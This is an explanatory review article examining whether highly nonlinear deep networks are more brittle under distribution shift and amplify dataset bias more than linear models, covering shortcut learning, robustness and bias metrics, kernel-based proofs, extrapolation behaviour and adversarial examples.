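# Whether highly nonlinear deep models are more brittle under distribution shift and amplify dataset bias more than simpler models

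## The claim and how it is measured

A machine-learning model is a function that takes inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph or the readings in a patient's record, and returns a prediction. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called parameters, until the predictions fit examples with known answers. The simplest models in wide use are linear, which means they multiply each input by a weight and base the prediction on the sum. Logistic regression, a standard tool in medical statistics, works this way. Deep neural networks pass the inputs through many layers of units and can represent curves, thresholds and interactions between inputs, which a weighted sum cannot.

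A common claim is that the more nonlinear a model is, the more accuracy it loses under distribution shift and the more it exaggerates the biases in its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. A model exaggerates a bias when, for example, its predictions link a label to a group of people more strongly than the training data does. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) come close to a general version of the claim in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, where they suggest that a tendency to pick up misleading cues is "a fundamental characteristic of deep nonlinear architectures". Some critics argue that deep networks fail because the functions they learn are too simple, and others that larger models are more robust.

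### The argument for each half

The argument that flexible models are more brittle is that they fit finer detail than linear models do. Both capture the broad pattern in the training data, but a flexible model also fits bends in curves, thresholds and interactions between inputs. Some of that detail is specific to the hospital, year or camera that produced the data, and it is the first thing to change when the source changes. A linear model never used the detail, so it loses nothing when the detail changes. Hand (2006) had already argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that coarse features of the data are more likely to persist than the fine ones that elaborate models fit.

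Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, worked out a case in which the argument is provably right. They split the best possible prediction rule in the training environment into a linear part and a nonlinear remainder, here called g. The new environment has the same linear part but a different remainder, h, and the inputs follow the same distribution in both places. An ideal flexible model carries g into the new environment, while an ideal linear model carries only the linear part. Leaving aside noise that neither can predict, the flexible model's mean squared error is the average of (h − g)², and the linear model's is the average of h². Subtracting the second from the first gives

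flexible error − linear error = E[g²] − 2E[gh],

where E stands for an average over the inputs. The linear model therefore wins whenever E[gh] / E[g²] is below one half.

In the simplest case, the bend keeps its shape and only shrinks. If 80% of it remains after the shift, the flexible model's error is 0.04 and the linear model's is 0.64, in units of E[g²]. If only 40% remains, the errors are 0.36 and 0.16, so the linear model is more accurate. The two errors are equal when half the bend remains. Limited training data can raise this threshold because a flexible model may estimate its rule less precisely, but good regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme fits) can prevent that.

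Lin and colleagues point to missing information as a reason a nonlinear relationship might not hold under distribution shift. A hospital record contains test results but not the patient's true state of health, so a model uses combinations of test results as a proxy for what is missing. A new measuring device or a different mix of patients can change what the proxy means. Incomplete measurement also obscures the fine details of a relationship more than its broad shape. In the textbook case where the true state and its measurement are jointly normal with correlation r, the degree-k component of their relation to the outcome is multiplied by r^k. With r at 0.5, the linear component halves and the cubic component falls to an eighth.

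Nonlinear rules are not unstable in general. Many laws of physics are nonlinear and hold everywhere. A linear relationship can also change when a policy changes, and a linear model based on it will then fail. The first half of the claim therefore depends on whether the parts of a relationship that change from place to place are mostly its nonlinear parts, which is an empirical question.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) suggest in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* that a high-capacity model might amplify bias because it can extract features that mark group membership as well as those that mark the class, and adding the group features raises its confidence and lowers its training loss. If a label is more common in one group than in another, knowing a person's group helps to predict the label. A flexible model may be able to work out the group from the other inputs even where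 nobody recorded it.

A model can use group membership to predict a label without exaggerating the link between them. The exaggeration comes when the model turns probabilities into decisions. Suppose 70% of a group has some label, and a model with no other evidence must predict yes or no for each member. It makes the fewest mistakes by predicting yes for everyone, so 70% in the data becomes 100% in the predictions. The same arithmetic applies to a linear model if some weighted sum of the inputs reveals the group. It even gives a reason to expect deep models to amplify bias less than simpler ones, if they extract better evidence about each individual and so rely less on the group.

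### Four meanings of "more complex"

One network can be more complex than another in its activation function, its depth, its number of parameters or the nonlinearity of the function it learns. The activation function is the operation that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The common ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, and tanh maps every value into the range from −1 to 1. Depth is the number of layers. The parameter count is the number of adjustable weights, which grows with depth and with width, the number of units per layer. Nonlinearity is how far the learned input-output function departs from a weighted sum, and it is a property of the trained model rather than its design.

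Two inputs are enough to show the difference between a linear and a nonlinear rule. Let x₁ and x₂ each be either −1 (low) or 1 (high). The rule "yes if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" is linear. It gives yes only when both inputs are high, and a straight line on a graph separates the yes from the no. The rule "yes if exactly one input is high" is nonlinear, and no weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with a threshold can reproduce it. The sum would have to exceed the threshold at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where its values are w₁ − w₂ and w₂ − w₁. These add up to zero, so the threshold must be below zero. The sum would also have to stay at or under the threshold at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where its values again add up to zero, so the threshold must be zero or more, which is a contradiction. Two ReLU units can reproduce the rule. One computes x₁ − x₂, the other computes x₂ − x₁, and each replaces negative values with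 zero. Their total is 2 when the inputs differ and 0 when they agree.

A model can easily have some of the four properties without the others. A network with fifty layers and a million parameters still computes only a weighted sum of its inputs if its units apply no activation function, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. A large ReLU network may also learn a function that is almost linear. Lin and colleagues stress that parameter count alone does not determine how simple a model is, and that a strongly regularised nonlinear model may be simpler in practice than its label implies. Whether a rule is linear also depends on the inputs. The rule "exactly one is high" becomes linear if the linear model receives the product x₁x₂ as a third input.

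Experiments differ in which property they vary. Hermann and colleagues changed the activation function while keeping the starting weights and data fixed, and varied depth and width in separate runs. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) kept the activation function fixed and varied model size. One of its experiments widened a network, and another raised the number of random ReLU features feeding a logistic regression from 1 to 10,000. The largest models were overparameterised, meaning they could fit every training example without error. These size experiments provide direct evidence about capacity, the range of functions a model can fit, but only indirect evidence about nonlinearity.

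### Kinds of distribution shift

A model can withstand one kind of distribution shift and fail under another. Here, x denotes the inputs, y the label and p their probabilities.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the relation p(y | x) between inputs and label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. The argument for brittleness is much weaker here, because a curve that the model learned correctly stays correct, at least where the training data cover the new range of inputs. A linear model, however, may do badly. Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.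 The best straight line is then y = x − 1/6. If the inputs move to between 2 and 3, that line predicts about 2.8 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. A flexible model could have learned the curve, although it may extrapolate no better.

Under label shift, the frequency of each label, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x | y), does not. For example, an epidemic makes a disease more common without altering its symptoms. Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so the same input now has a different correct answer. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this can happen when the classes depend on a frame of reference. For example, an income that counts as high in one country may be middling in another. The result by Lin and colleagues concerns concept shift.

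Often what changes is the mix of people or situations. Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, give the example of a rural clinic and a general hospital, whose patients differ in age and background. Neither covariate shift nor label shift describes this well, on their account, because disease does not cause a patient's age and symptoms do not cause the disease. In the notation of *ProME* (2026), the training data are a mixture of groups,

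P = π₁Q₁ + π₂Q₂ + … ,

where each Q is the distribution within one group and each π is that group's share. In subpopulation shift the shares change and the distributions within the groups may stay exactly as they were.

The damage depends on how much the group shares change, in which direction, and how far the model's error rates differ between groups, as *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows. With two groups, the change in average error is the change in one group's share times the difference between the two error rates. Suppose a hypothetical model errs on 5% of the majority and 40% of a minority. If the minority grows from 5% to 50% of cases, the average error rises from 6.75% to 22.5%, even though the model's prediction for any given case stays the same.

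### Core and shortcut features

Whether a model is brittle under distribution shift and whether it amplifies bias both depend on which properties of the input it relies on. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a standard test case called Waterbirds, a set of images made by placing pictures of birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land; only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The bird's appearance, including its bill, feet and plumage, is a core feature, which means it determines the label even when the background changes. The background is a shortcut feature, which means it goes with the label in the training set only through a spurious correlation that need not hold elsewhere.

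Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) formalize the distinction in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. They divide the input x into a core part, whose distribution given the label is the same in training and testing, and a shortcut part, whose distribution given the label differs between the two.

A model can rely on a shortcut that predicts the label less well than the core feature if the shortcut is easier to extract. Hermann and colleagues use "predictivity" for how reliably a feature indicates the training labels and "availability" for how easily a model can extract it. In their terms, a shortcut is more available but less predictive than the core feature. In bird classification, for example, a background that fills most of the frame is a plausible shortcut, while the shape of a bird's bill takes up few pixels.

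Under these definitions, a shortcut can be linear. If the amount of blue in a photograph correlates with the label, a linear model will give blue a large weight. Hardly anyone disputes that deep networks use shortcuts, but the first half of the claim requires that they rely on shortcuts more than a linear model would, given the same data. Reliance on shortcuts also connects the two halves of the claim, because it produces biased predictions about people when the shortcut is a person's sex rather than a stretch of water.

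### Measuring the damage from a shift

The obvious measure compares a model's accuracy on new data like its training data (in-distribution accuracy) with its accuracy on data that differ from them (out-of-distribution accuracy). The difference is the shift gap:

shift gap = in-distribution accuracy − out-of-distribution accuracy.

A small gap does not necessarily mean a model is robust. A model that gives the same answer to every input has no gap as long as the label frequencies don't change. *TimeSynth* (2026) reports a similar result in forecasting, where linear models looked stable under drift in a signal's frequency only because their forecasts had collapsed to a simple oscillation or to the overall average. An accurate model can have a larger gap because its accuracy has more room to drop.

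Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed effective robustness to deal with this. They first evaluate many ordinary models on both kinds of test data and fit a trend line, β, which gives the out-of-distribution accuracy to expect from a model with a given in-distribution accuracy. Then, for a model f,

effective robustness of f = out-of-distribution accuracy of f − β(in-distribution accuracy of f).

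A model above the line has positive effective robustness. The line is straight only after the accuracies are rescaled, usually with the logit, which turns an accuracy a into log(a / (1 − a)) and so stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) used the similar probit scale and found such lines across a wide range of models.

The choice of measure can reverse a verdict. The two models in this table are hypothetical.

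| | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Shift gap | Trend line predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 74% | 6 points | 75% | −1 point |
| Model B | 92% | 82% | 10 points | 80% | +2 points |

A is more robust than B as measured by the shift gap. Yet B is still more accurate after the shift, and its accuracy there is higher than its in-distribution accuracy would predict, while A's is slightly lower. A also does better on relative growth in error: its error rate grows by a factor of 1.3, from 20% to 26%, while B's more than doubles, from 8% to 18%. If A is a logistic regression and B a deep network, the claim that the deep network suffers more is true when measured by the shift gap but false when measured by effective robustness.

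Effective robustness is the more informative of the two measures for a claim about nonlinearity itself, because it removes the part of the gap that comes with higher accuracy. If nonlinearity made models brittle, nonlinear models should fall below a line fitted to linear ones. This comparison is weaker where linear models never reach the accuracy of deep ones, because the line must then be extended beyond the data used to fit it. Taori and colleagues also acknowledge that on other shifts the baseline may depend on architecture as well as accuracy. As *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out, the usual version also relies on a single in-distribution test set, which is a problem when the models were trained on different data. Because a model can be well above the line and still have low out-of-distribution accuracy,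 *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) calls for both high effective robustness and high out-of-distribution accuracy.

### Measuring bias

Averages hide failures on small groups. Worst-group error brings them out by taking the highest error rate among groups that the researcher has defined beforehand:

worst-group error of f = the maximum, over groups g, of P(f(x) ≠ y | g).

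Waterbirds has four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network with 50 layers, in the standard way by minimising the average loss over all training examples. Its average error on test images was 2.7%, but its error on the worst group was 40.0%. Worst-group error is also an upper limit on average error under subpopulation shift, when the shares of the groups change but the groups themselves stay the same.

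Bias amplification compares the predictions with the data instead of with the right answer for each person. For a group in which the label is more common than elsewhere,

bias amplification = P(model predicts the label | group) − P(label | group).

If 70% of a group has the label and the model predicts it for 78%, the amplification is 8 percentage points. A value of zero means the predictions are as biased as the data, not that they are unbiased, and a negative value means the model reduces the bias.

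The full version comes from Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, and averages over all pairs of group and label:

BiasAmp = average over pairs of [ s × (P(model predicts the label | group) − P(label | group)) ].

The sign s is +1 where group and label occur together more often than they would by chance, and −1 otherwise, so predicting a rare label even less often also counts as amplification. If a second group in the example has the label in 30% of cases and the model predicts it for 26%, that pair adds 4 points, and the average over the two groups is 6. The formula measures how the group influences the predicted label. Wang and Russakovsky separately measure how the label influences a model's prediction of the group. The earlier measure that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2017 combined the two effects and had other flaws.

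Worst-group error and bias amplification can diverge because amplification depends only on totals. Suppose 70 people in a group of 100 have the label. A model that misses 10 of them and wrongly gives the label to 10 of the other 30 still predicts it for 70 people. Its bias amplification for that group is zero, even though it is wrong about one person in five.

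## Experiments and proofs that change only the activation function

A fair test of nonlinearity changes only that property. Replacing every ReLU with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, turns a neural network into a linear model with the same layers, number of parameters and starting weights. If the ReLU version relies more on shortcuts, its size cannot be the reason. Hermann and colleagues ran this comparison on artificial data and supported it with a proof, and their work is the most direct evidence for the claim.

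### Data with a known shortcut

The artificial data let Hermann and colleagues set a feature's availability separately from its predictivity, which here means the probability that the feature alone gives the right label.

Every example has a label y, which is −1 or 1, and two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature z₁ and a core feature z₂. Each follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred on μ₁y for the shortcut and μ₂y for the core feature, so its sign is a guess at the label. A larger μ moves the classes further apart and raises predictivity: μ = 1.28 gives 90%, and μ = 1.04 gives 85%. The network does not receive z₁ and z₂ directly. It receives 100 numbers,

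x = a₁z₁w₁ + a₂z₂w₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and a₁ and a₂ set the availability of each feature. A large a is like an object that fills much of a photograph.

Raising a feature's availability adds no information about the label, so an ideal classifier would ignore the change. It would still make some use of the shortcut, because two imperfect features usually predict the label better than one. If the shortcut is 85% predictive, the core feature is 90% predictive, and the two have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, the ideal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut.

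For this reason the measure counts only excess reliance. It uses the model's decisions at 900 test points on a grid of z₁ and z₂ values. Reliance is how closely these decisions follow a rule based on the shortcut alone, minus how closely they follow a rule based on the core feature alone, on a scale from −1 to 1. Then

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal linear classifier.

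### What the networks relied on

The main experiments used 3,200 training examples in which the core feature had a predictivity of 90%. Networks with eight layers of 128 ReLU units preferred the more available of two equally predictive features. When the gap in availability was large enough, they preferred the shortcut even though it was less predictive. One such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53.

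Hermann and colleagues compared activation functions in networks with two layers of 128 units. The shortcut and core features were equally predictive, but the shortcut was 32 times as available. ReLU and tanh networks had a larger shortcut bias than linear networks, and a single hidden layer was enough to produce the difference. The paper describes the linear models as "relatively unbiased", which is weaker than saying they had no bias.

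Shortcut bias also grew with depth in ReLU networks trained on data in which the shortcut was 64 times as available as the core feature and 85% predictive. This is weaker evidence about nonlinearity because each extra layer also adds parameters.

The same preference appeared in images. ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, classified pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. Enlarging the shortcut object made the network rely on it more. If the object was large enough, the network relied on it even when the other object predicted the class better.

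On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 became more accurate on images where bird and background agreed and less accurate where they conflicted. Both changes were much larger than an optimal classifier would show. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey made the model rely more on the bird. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a smile affected predictions of the label "attractive" much as the background had affected predictions on Waterbirds.

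The image results show that a deep network can overuse a shortcut. The network was compared with an idealised classifier, not a linear model trained on the same pixels, so the results do not show that a linear model would use the shortcut less.

### The kernel argument

The proof relies on the neural tangent kernel, a function K(x, x′) that describes how much a small training step on example x′ changes the network's output at x. Formally,

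K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output at x changes with each parameter. In an ordinary network K changes during training. In an infinitely wide network that starts from suitably scaled random weights and trains in tiny steps, K stays fixed, and it determines what the network learns.

Such a kernel has patterns called eigenfunctions. Averaging an eigenfunction over the data, with K as the weights, gives the same eigenfunction multiplied by a constant, its eigenvalue. The learned function is a mixture of eigenfunctions, and the network learns those with larger eigenvalues faster.

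The activation function determines K. Without one, K is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs. For ReLU, Hermann and colleagues use the product of the inputs' lengths and a curved function of the angle between them. They then simplify the data to two tight clusters centred on m and −m, where m = (a₁μ₁, a₂μ₂). The linear kernel has only one pattern with a non-zero eigenvalue,

φ(x) = (m · x) / |m|².

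Their approximate ReLU kernel has this pattern and a curved one,

φ′(x) = (|x| / |m|) × (1 + cos²θ) / 2,

where θ is the angle between x and m.

The next step is to multiply one feature's availability by a factor b and compare the learned functions before and after using a normalised alignment, which equals 1 when one function is a positive multiple of the other. The linear network has a single pattern, so the change can only scale its function, and the alignment stays at 1 for any b. The ReLU network has two patterns, and the change alters their weights by slightly different amounts, so the shape of the function changes too.

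To find out which feature matters more, Hermann and colleagues differentiate the alignment with respect to each feature's b, at b = 1. For ReLU the two features give equal results up to the eighth derivative. At the ninth, sensitivity to feature 1 minus sensitivity to feature 2 is

5670 × (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ × (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) / |m|¹⁸.

Only the bracket with the minus sign can be negative, so the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ. Whether that is also the more available feature depends on the sign of

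(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂).

A positive value means a bias towards the more available feature, and a negative value means a bias towards the less available one. Suppose μ₁ = 0.5, μ₂ = 1 and a₂ = 1. With unit variance, these values of μ give predictivities of 69% and 84%.

| a₁ | a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂² | a₁ − a₂ | Product | Favoured feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5625 − 1 = −0.4375 | 0.5 | −0.22 | Feature 2, the more predictive |
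| 3 | 2.25 − 1 = 1.25 | 2 | 2.5 | Feature 1, the more available |

The preference switches at a₁ = 2, where the two products aμ are equal. When the features are equally predictive, the preference is always for the more available one.

### How far the proof reaches

The theorem covers very wide two-layer networks, so it does not explain the effect of depth. It also replaces the curved function in the ReLU kernel with a quadratic, 0.265(1 + u)², where u is the cosine of the angle. The fit is reasonable but not exact. The quadratic gives 1.06 at u = 1 and 0.265 at u = 0, while the true values are 1 and 0.318. Hermann and colleagues checked the approximation by fitting the actual ReLU kernel to 50 examples and found the same pattern of preferences.

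A more serious problem is the assumption that the clusters are very tight. As the clusters shrink, almost every example falls on the correct side of zero, so both features approach 100% predictivity. Then μ measures only the distance between the class centres, and the formula no longer describes a choice between a reliable feature and an unreliable one. The check with 50 examples has the same weakness, because its clusters had a standard deviation of 0.01 and even the weaker feature had its centres at 0.1 and −0.1, ten standard deviations from zero.

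The effect in the proof is also tiny. In the example with a₁ = 3, doubling a₁ multiplies the weight of the linear pattern by 1.6923 and the weight of the curved pattern by 1.6934. Making either feature 10% more available changes the alignment by less than one part in ten trillion. Even a 64-fold increase in a₁ changes it by about three parts in 100,000. An effect this small cannot account for a shortcut bias of 0.53, so the proof does not establish that shortcut bias is "an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures", and the evidence for that claim comes from the experiments.

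The theorem shows that the alignment score of linear networks stays constant, not that these networks ignore availability. The linear pattern m · x itself depends on availability. In terms of the hidden features, it is proportional to a₁²μ₁z₁ + a₂²μ₂z₂. In the example with a₁ = 3, the less predictive feature gets 4.5 times the weight of the other.

A linear model trained to convergence on overlapping classes can correct for a change in an input's scale. If an input becomes 64 times larger, ordinary least squares makes its weight 64 times smaller, and the predictions stay the same. Stopping early or penalising large weights prevents a full correction. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) suggests that scale matters in practice, since whitening puts all directions of the input on the same scale.

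Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, challenge the proof more directly. They call the assumption of tight clusters "somewhat risky", because real data are scattered, and they find that linear networks favour shortcuts once the clusters have realistic spread. In their model most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut agrees with the label. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, a linear network trained with squared error gives a cluster's direction a weight of size

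πd / (v + πd²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, d is the distance of its centre from the origin and v is the average variance within clusters. Take d = 1. With v = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and a cluster with 5% gets 0.05. With v = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so the large cluster's advantage almost disappears. Assuming tight clusters therefore hides a reason for linear models to rely on shortcuts.

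This does not contradict the experiments, because the two papers measure different things. Lim and colleagues' formula gives the weights of the best-fitting linear function. Hermann and colleagues define shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the optimal linear classifier, so a linear network that reaches this optimum has zero bias by definition, however much it uses the shortcut. The experiments support the claim that nonlinear networks use an available shortcut more than the best linear rule does.

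Lim and colleagues also found support for the idea of availability in real images. In a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels matched the kernel's leading patterns better than the true labels did on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

### Failure without a shortcut

*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer ReLU network can fail under distribution shift even when its training data contain no spurious correlation. It also shows that the failure disappears when the identity function replaces ReLU.

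Their data contain core features, which are positive for one class and negative for the other, and background features, which are positive for both classes and unrelated to the label. After the shift, the background features are negative, but the core features still determine the label perfectly.

The failure comes from the way ReLU units specialise. Early in training, each of many units becomes active for nearly all examples of one class and almost none of the other. Examples of the first class push the unit's weight on a background feature up, and examples of the second class push it down, but an example has an effect only if the unit is active. Suppose the background feature averages 0.5 in both classes, which are equally common. In a linear network every unit is always active, so the net push is proportional to

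0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.

If a ReLU unit is active for 99% of one class and 1% of the other, the push is instead about

0.5 × 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.245.

The unit therefore accumulates weight on a feature that is useless for the task. This does no harm while the background stays positive, but a negative background lowers the unit's total input and can switch the unit off, which also removes the core features' contribution. Zhang and colleagues proved that the ReLU network's loss falls close to zero on data like the training data but remains large after the shift. In the linear network, the weights on background features stay close to zero.

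This is stronger theoretical support for the brittleness claim than the kernel argument, because the predicted loss is large and the mechanism does not require tight clusters. The same contamination appeared in simulations with other activation functions, with other training algorithms, and when the core features had a nonlinear relation to the label. However, the shift is severe because it reverses the sign of every background feature.

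### Tasks that a linear model cannot solve

In Hermann and colleagues' main experiments and Zhang and colleagues' proof, a weighted sum of the inputs gives the best answer. The linear model already has the right form, so a more flexible model can at best match it. But a weighted sum of the inputs works poorly for many real tasks, such as identifying a bird in a photo whatever its position and background.

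Suppose the label follows the rule "yes if exactly one of two inputs is high", which no linear model can represent. All four combinations are equally common, and a third input is a shortcut that agrees with the label in a random 95% of training examples. Flipping both of the first two inputs leaves the label unchanged, so logistic regression, given enough data, gives them almost no weight and relies on the shortcut. Its accuracy is 95% in training and 50% if the shortcut no longer predicts the label. A nonlinear model that learns the rule is always right in both settings.

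Standard training may not learn the rule. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses this kind of task and proves that an amount of data large enough to learn the rule without a linear shortcut is too small when the shortcut is present. But a network that learns only the shortcut does only as badly as logistic regression.

Even when a network learns both kinds of feature, the easier one can still account for most of its internal activity. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that classified an easy linear feature and a hard nonlinear feature perfectly on new data. The easy feature explained more than 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer, and the hard one about 5%. The paper links this to availability, since networks tend to learn the easy feature first.

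The choice of nonlinear activation function can also affect which features a network uses. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of an object, either of which was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, and their accuracy was no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. Activation functions optimised for the digit or the photograph made networks rely more on that part of the image, although with enough training the networks returned mainly to the simpler features. All of these networks were nonlinear, so having a nonlinear activation function does not by itself determine which features a network will use.

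### Beyond the training range

Theory and experiments show that ReLU networks behave in a mostly regular way on inputs outside the range of the training data. Along any straight path away from the origin, each unit eventually stays on or stays off, and from then on the output changes linearly. This counts against the idea that these networks are brittle because they behave erratically outside that range.

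Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved how quickly predictions become linear away from the origin in very wide two-layer networks trained with squared error. The gap between the network's slope at distance t from the origin and its final slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In their experiments with networks of different widths and depths, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range explained more than 99% of the variation. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) extends the theorem to networks with any number of layers.

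ReLU networks fail on most curved relationships outside the training range because their predictions become nearly linear there. Xu and colleagues found large errors for quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. Whether a linear model does better depends on the curve. For y = x² with training inputs between 0 and 1, a network that fits the curve and continues at its final slope predicts 5 at x = 3, which is closer to the true value of 9 than the best straight line's 2.8. For y = sin(πx) over the same training range, the best straight line is closer. At x = 2 the true value is 0, and the line predicts 0.64, while the network continues downwards and predicts about −3.1.

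Linear models have a clear advantage when the true relationship is linear and the training data are narrow. A linear model needs only enough independent examples to determine its weights. A ReLU network can have one slope for positive inputs and another for negative inputs, so it needs examples of both. Xu and colleagues proved that very wide two-layer ReLU networks recover a linear relationship everywhere if there are enough training examples and they cover every direction from the origin. When they restricted some inputs to one sign, or fixed one input at a constant, the errors were much larger. They connect this to spurious correlations. If camels appear only in deserts, the training data lack some combinations of animal and background, and the network may extrapolate wrongly to them.

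Other activation functions extrapolate differently. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a tanh network's output levels off at a constant, while a ReLU network's output grows without limit. Extrapolation is harder to predict with GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. A single GELU unit's output grows in one direction and approaches zero in the other, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network whose output diverged in both directions.

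In experiments by Xu and colleagues, networks extrapolated well when the activation function resembled the relationship they had to learn. Two-layer networks that squared each unit's input extrapolated a quadratic function well. Four-layer versions did not, because each additional layer raised the degree of the polynomial. The more nonlinear model was more brittle here, but a linear model would also have failed because it cannot represent a quadratic.

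Transformers, the networks behind current language models, give a similar result on longer inputs. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (*Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, 2026) trained small transformers to copy sequences of 2 to 10 symbols. A standard model failed completely on longer sequences. Changing how the model encoded each symbol's position helped, and replacing its nonlinear functions with ones tuned on sequences of up to 15 symbols improved accuracy further, including on sequences of 16 to 20. Across the paper's simple algorithmic tasks, functions tuned for one task seldom helped on another, and many of the tuned models did worse than a standard transformer on tasks they were not tuned for.

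## The opposite explanation, that networks rely on functions that are too simple

Some researchers think deep networks fail because the functions they learn are too simple. In their view, a network can represent very complicated functions, but training usually produces one that is close to linear or depends on a single easy-to-learn feature. If they are right, making networks less nonlinear would not fix brittleness and could make it worse.

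### Adversarial examples in linear models

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model fail. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. With changes that were hard to see, they made AlexNet, a leading image network at the time, label photographs of other things as ostriches. They described the functions networks learn as "fairly discontinuous" and suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of input space, too rare to turn up in a test set but close to almost every image.

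Their measurements already gave a reason to doubt that nonlinearity was responsible. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, they calculated the average change per pixel that reduced a model's accuracy to zero. It was 0.062 for a linear classifier, and 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with a smooth nonlinear activation function. The networks were therefore about as easy to fool as the linear classifier, although they were much more accurate on ordinary digits.

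Szegedy and colleagues also calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a small difference between two inputs. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, which can shrink the difference between two numbers or leave it unchanged but never enlarge it, so any enlargement comes from the weights. Multiplying the limits for AlexNet's eight layers gives an upper limit of about 790,000 times, though the real amplification may be far smaller.

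Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that nobody needs extreme nonlinearity to explain adversarial examples, because linear models have them too. A linear model's score is the sum of each input xᵢ times its weight wᵢ. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most damaging way to raise the score is to add ε to every input with a positive weight and subtract ε from every input with a negative weight, which means adding ε·sign(w). The score then rises by

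ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n,

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. With 1,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score moves by 1. Each input has barely changed, but all the changes push in the same direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.1, they typically move the score by only about 0.03, which is why random noise does so little harm.

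The same idea gives a quick attack on a deep network. The attacker calculates the gradient, the slope of the network's loss with respect to each input, and moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues changed an image network's label for a photograph with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. They took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks behave almost linearly around an image. ReLU networks are built from linear pieces, and engineers keep them that way because they are easier to train.

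They then compared three kinds of model on MNIST with ε = 0.25. One was a maxout network, a deep network whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. Another was a radial-basis network, which is strongly nonlinear because its units respond only to inputs close to a stored centre.

| Model | Error on adversarial digits | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
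| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Radial-basis network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The radial-basis network's result gives limited support to the idea that more nonlinearity can help. The network got more than half of the adversarial digits wrong, and its main advantage was that it assigned almost no confidence to those answers. Radial-basis units also generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that resisted attacks had high error even on their training data. The difference between the linear classifier and the maxout network is weaker evidence, because the attack uses a linear approximation, which fits a linear model better than a nonlinear one.

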